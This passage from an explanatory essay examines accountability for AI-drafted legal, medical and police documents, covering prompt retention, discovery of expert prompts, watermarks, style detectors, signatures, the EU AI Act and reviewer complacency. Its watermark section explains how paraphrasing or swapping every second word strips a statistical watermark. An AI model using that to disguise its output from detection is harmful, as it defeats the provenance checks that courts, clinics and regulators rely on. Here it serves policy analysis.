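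The firm can avoid this by keeping the prompts and outputs in its own files, where it already keeps the client's secrets. Text takes up very little space, but the bigger problem is that a record can leak or an opponent can obtain it in discovery. A doctor's saved recording contains everything the patient said, including what the doctor sensibly left out of the note. Retention periods should therefore differ. Police should keep a draft for as long as the case can be reopened, while a clinic might delete a recording once the patient has had a fair chance to correct the note.

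Privilege is the other objection. Under *Heppner*, *Warner* and *Morgan*, protection for a chat depends on who typed it and why. Testifying experts get the least protection. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell*, a lawsuit over whether an oil terminal in Connecticut is ready for rising seas, the plaintiffs' expert, the historian Naomi Oreskes, used GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 to narrow millions of documents to a set she could read. Shell wanted the prompts. In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish ordered the plaintiffs to hand them over because the way an expert selects her documents is part of her method, according to Twigger's *When Expert AI Prompts Become Evidence*.

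The plaintiffs argued that Oreskes had used search terms, not prompts, and had read every document the model returned. Twigger replies that a language model estimates relevance instead of matching words as a keyword search does. A different phrasing can therefore return different documents and lead to a different opinion. The district judge suspended the order in June while he considered an objection. Farrish's reasoning is sound for experts, whose methods the other side has always been entitled to test. Extending it to a lawyer's own drafts would be a mistake, since lawyers would then ask the model fewer hard questions about their weak points.

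A general rule could require the author to keep the first draft and the prompts, and let others see them only if a specific dispute arises about where a passage came from. A judge would then read them first. These records would let someone find out later how a false statement got into a document, though they would not stop it from reaching a reader.

### How a statistical watermark works

A watermark is a pattern that software hides in a text so that a detector can recognise it later. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues described the best-known method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before the model picks each word, the software uses a secret key and the previous word to divide the vocabulary at random into marked and unmarked words, then makes the marked words slightly more likely. (Models work with pieces of words, but the logic is the same.) A reader notices nothing, because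 the division changes with every word.

The detector needs the key but not the model. It repeats the divisions and counts the marked words. If a share γ of the vocabulary is marked each time, a person who knows nothing of the key will use about γT marked words in a text of T words. When the detector finds g of them, it calculates

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The z-score is the number of extra marked words divided by the typical variation due to chance. In a 200-word text with half the vocabulary marked, a person would use about 100 marked words, give or take 7. If the detector finds 130, z is 30 ÷ 7.07, or about 4.2. An unmarked text would score that high about once in 90,000 tries.

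If someone rewrites half of the text, the untouched 100 words still contain about 65 marked ones, but the new 100 contain only about 50, as any human text would. The expected total is then 115 and z falls to about 2.1. About one unmarked text in 60 would score that high by chance, which is far too high an error rate to support an accusation. Longer documents withstand rewriting better, and an 800-word text rewritten in the same proportion would still score about 4.2.

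The example assumes that the rewriting comes in one block. Because the division depends on the previous word, changing a word also spoils the evidence from the next one, so replacing every second word would remove nearly all of the mark. Asking another model to paraphrase the text has the same effect and takes seconds.

Legal and official writing also leaves little room for a watermark. A model can hide a pattern only where several words would do equally well, and a statute number, a party's name or a quotation has only one correct form. Detection depends on the toolmaker's cooperation too. Google has put a watermark, SynthID, into text from Gemini, but a person can choose a model without one, or run an open model on her own computer and switch the watermark off.

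Even a perfect watermark would show only that a model produced the words, so a carefully checked brief and an unread one would carry the same mark. A hospital, where nobody is trying to hide anything, could use watermarks to estimate how many of its notes doctors leave unedited.

### Detectors that judge by style

Detectors that work without a watermark look for patterns in wording. They estimate the probability that a text is machine-written but cannot trace it to its source. OpenAI released such a tool in January 2023 and withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy. In the company's tests, it recognised 26 percent of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human-written ones.

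Detectors have improved since, and the one that Shah and Levy ran on federal complaints made almost no false flags. Such a low rate supports an estimate for a large group, but it may not apply to a particular person accused of using AI. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on essays by people who had learned English as a foreign language. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61 percent of these essays, while they were nearly always right about essays by American schoolchildren. The detectors treated plain, predictable wording as a sign of AI.

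Even a low rate of false flags can produce many false accusations. Suppose a tribunal tests 1,000 witness statements, 50 of them written by a model, with a detector that catches 80 percent of those and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. It will flag 40 statements correctly and 19 wrongly, so about a third of the flags will be wrong. The tribunal can check a suspect citation against the law reports, but it has no similar way to check which flags are wrong, and a wrongly flagged witness can only deny using a model. Using AI is also usually legal, so a correct flag may show only that a witness used it to check grammar. Detectors are better suited to research on thousands of documents than to decisions about one person.

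### What a cryptographic signature proves

A cryptographic signature is much stronger evidence, but it shows only that a particular key signed a particular file. Software reduces the file to a short code, called a hash, that changes completely if anyone alters even a comma. The signer's private key, which only she should have, turns the hash into a signature. Anyone with her matching public key can then check the signature against the file. A trusted time stamp also shows when the file was signed.

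A cryptographic signature does not show who applied it, because an assistant may have the key. It also does not show who or what wrote the text, whether the signer read it, or whether it is true. If LoDuca had signed his affidavit cryptographically, the cases would still have been invented. In Duranti's terms, the affidavit would have been authentic but not reliable.

Digital signatures would still help if institutions applied them to the right documents. If courts signed their published decisions, software could confirm within a second that an attached case is what the court issued, and *Varghese* would have failed that check. If a police department's software signed and time-stamped each first draft, nobody could replace it before trial without detection. Both uses require an office to protect its signing keys for decades and cancel any that leak, which is tedious and easy to neglect.

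### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires both marking and disclosure. Providers, the companies that supply AI systems, must mark generated text, sound and images in a machine-readable form and make them detectable as artificial, as far as this is technically feasible. They need not mark the output of tools that only help with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input.

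Organisations that use these systems have a separate duty to disclose when text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest is AI-generated. The exception is wide, because no disclosure is necessary if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

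The article has applied since August 2, 2026. In May, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed that providers with systems already on the market would have until December 2, 2026 to add the machine-readable marks. Under that timetable, both duties now apply in full.

Few of the documents that courts and offices act on come under the disclosure duty, because briefs, leases and police reports do not usually inform the public. The company that supplied the model must still mark the model's output. A government report such as Newfoundland's education plan would come under the duty if a European ministry published it. But the ministry would put its name on the report and could point to some process of review, so it would probably not need to disclose anything, even if the reviewers had missed 15 invented sources.

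The exception reflects the sensible idea that readers need a warning less when someone takes responsibility for the text. But it depends on whether a review took place, not on how good the review was. A stricter rule could require the publisher to name the person responsible and record what she checked.

### Should the toolmaker pay?

So far, nearly all the penalties have fallen on the people who signed the documents. AI companies usually disclaim responsibility for accuracy in their terms, which has helped them in court. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist had not believed the answer, and a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company's warnings meant that a reasonable reader would not have taken it as fact.

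This allocation makes sense for lawyers. A lawyer is paid to know whether a case exists, can easily check, and would check less if OpenAI paid for the mistakes. It makes less sense for a tenant with no lawyer or legal database, who is least able to protect herself. Her opponent may also lose money. In March 2026, the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in Chicago, alleging that ChatGPT had helped a woman reopen a settled disability claim and submit a large number of meritless filings against the company. Making the toolmaker pay for every bad filing would probably lead it to refuse legal questions, which would most hurt people who cannot afford lawyers.

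Holding companies liable for what they promise is easier to defend. Demir notes that publishers marketed some legal research tools as free of hallucinations, a claim that tests by Magesh and colleagues disproved. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission finalised an order requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000. The company had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether its service matched a human lawyer. A rule against untested claims still lets companies offer imperfect tools, as long as they describe them honestly.

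A new EU product liability directive, which treats software as a product, will apply to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It covers injury, damage to property and lost data, but not purely financial loss. A patient harmed because an AI scribe recorded the wrong drug might therefore have a claim against the scribe's maker, but a litigant who lost her case over an invented precedent would not.

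### Does anyone read before signing?

Most of these rules depend on a person noticing what is wrong with a draft, and the experiments on this are discouraging. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained deliberate errors. Although the messages were short and the doctors knew the subject, between 13 and 15 of them missed each error, and 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts went out unchanged.

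Better tools can make checking worse. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 recruiters assess job applications with help from an AI. Those who had a very good AI put in less effort and judged less accurately than those who had a mediocre one. Rare errors are also easier to miss than common ones. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images for a target missed 7 percent of targets that appeared in half of the images and 30 percent of targets that appeared in one image in a hundred. Reading a draft is a different task, but a reviewer may well be more likely to miss an invented case if the model produces one in a hundred briefs than if it produces one every day.

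People who sign machine-drafted documents often have no time to read them. A doctor who gets 20 notes a day of 500 words each, and reads 250 words a minute, needs 40 minutes a day to read them, before she compares anything with her memory. If the hospital bought the software to save her those 40 minutes, her signature shows only that she clicked a button. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly cannot do the checking the policies assign to them. He thinks the policies make matters worse, because they make poor tools look respectable and shift the blame to the person assigned to check them.

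Green's conclusion is too strong for documents whose errors can be looked up. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial with law students, found that those using a general reasoning model produced more invented material, while those using a tool that drew on real legal sources produced about as little as students without AI. Checking one citation against one paragraph is a smaller, more definite task than reading a fluent page for anything that seems wrong. The Home Office's asylum summaries lacked references to the interview transcript, so caseworkers had only the harder task.

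Offices can test whether reviewers are really checking drafts by planting errors in them, as police departments that use Draft One can. The errors should be realistic, such as a changed date or drug name. The office should count how many the reviewers correct and remove the rest before anyone relies on the drafts. It can also look at how long each draft was open before the reviewer signed it. If most reviewers miss most of the planted errors, the office should give each person fewer drafts or stop treating the signature as a check.

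Whoever decides how many drafts a reviewer must approve should also answer for the result. The Illinois court seems to have taken this view when it made a law firm pay more than its lawyer did for a faulty brief. A hospital or police department that gives its staff two minutes per document limits how carefully they can read it, so the employer as well as the employee should be penalized when a document goes unread.
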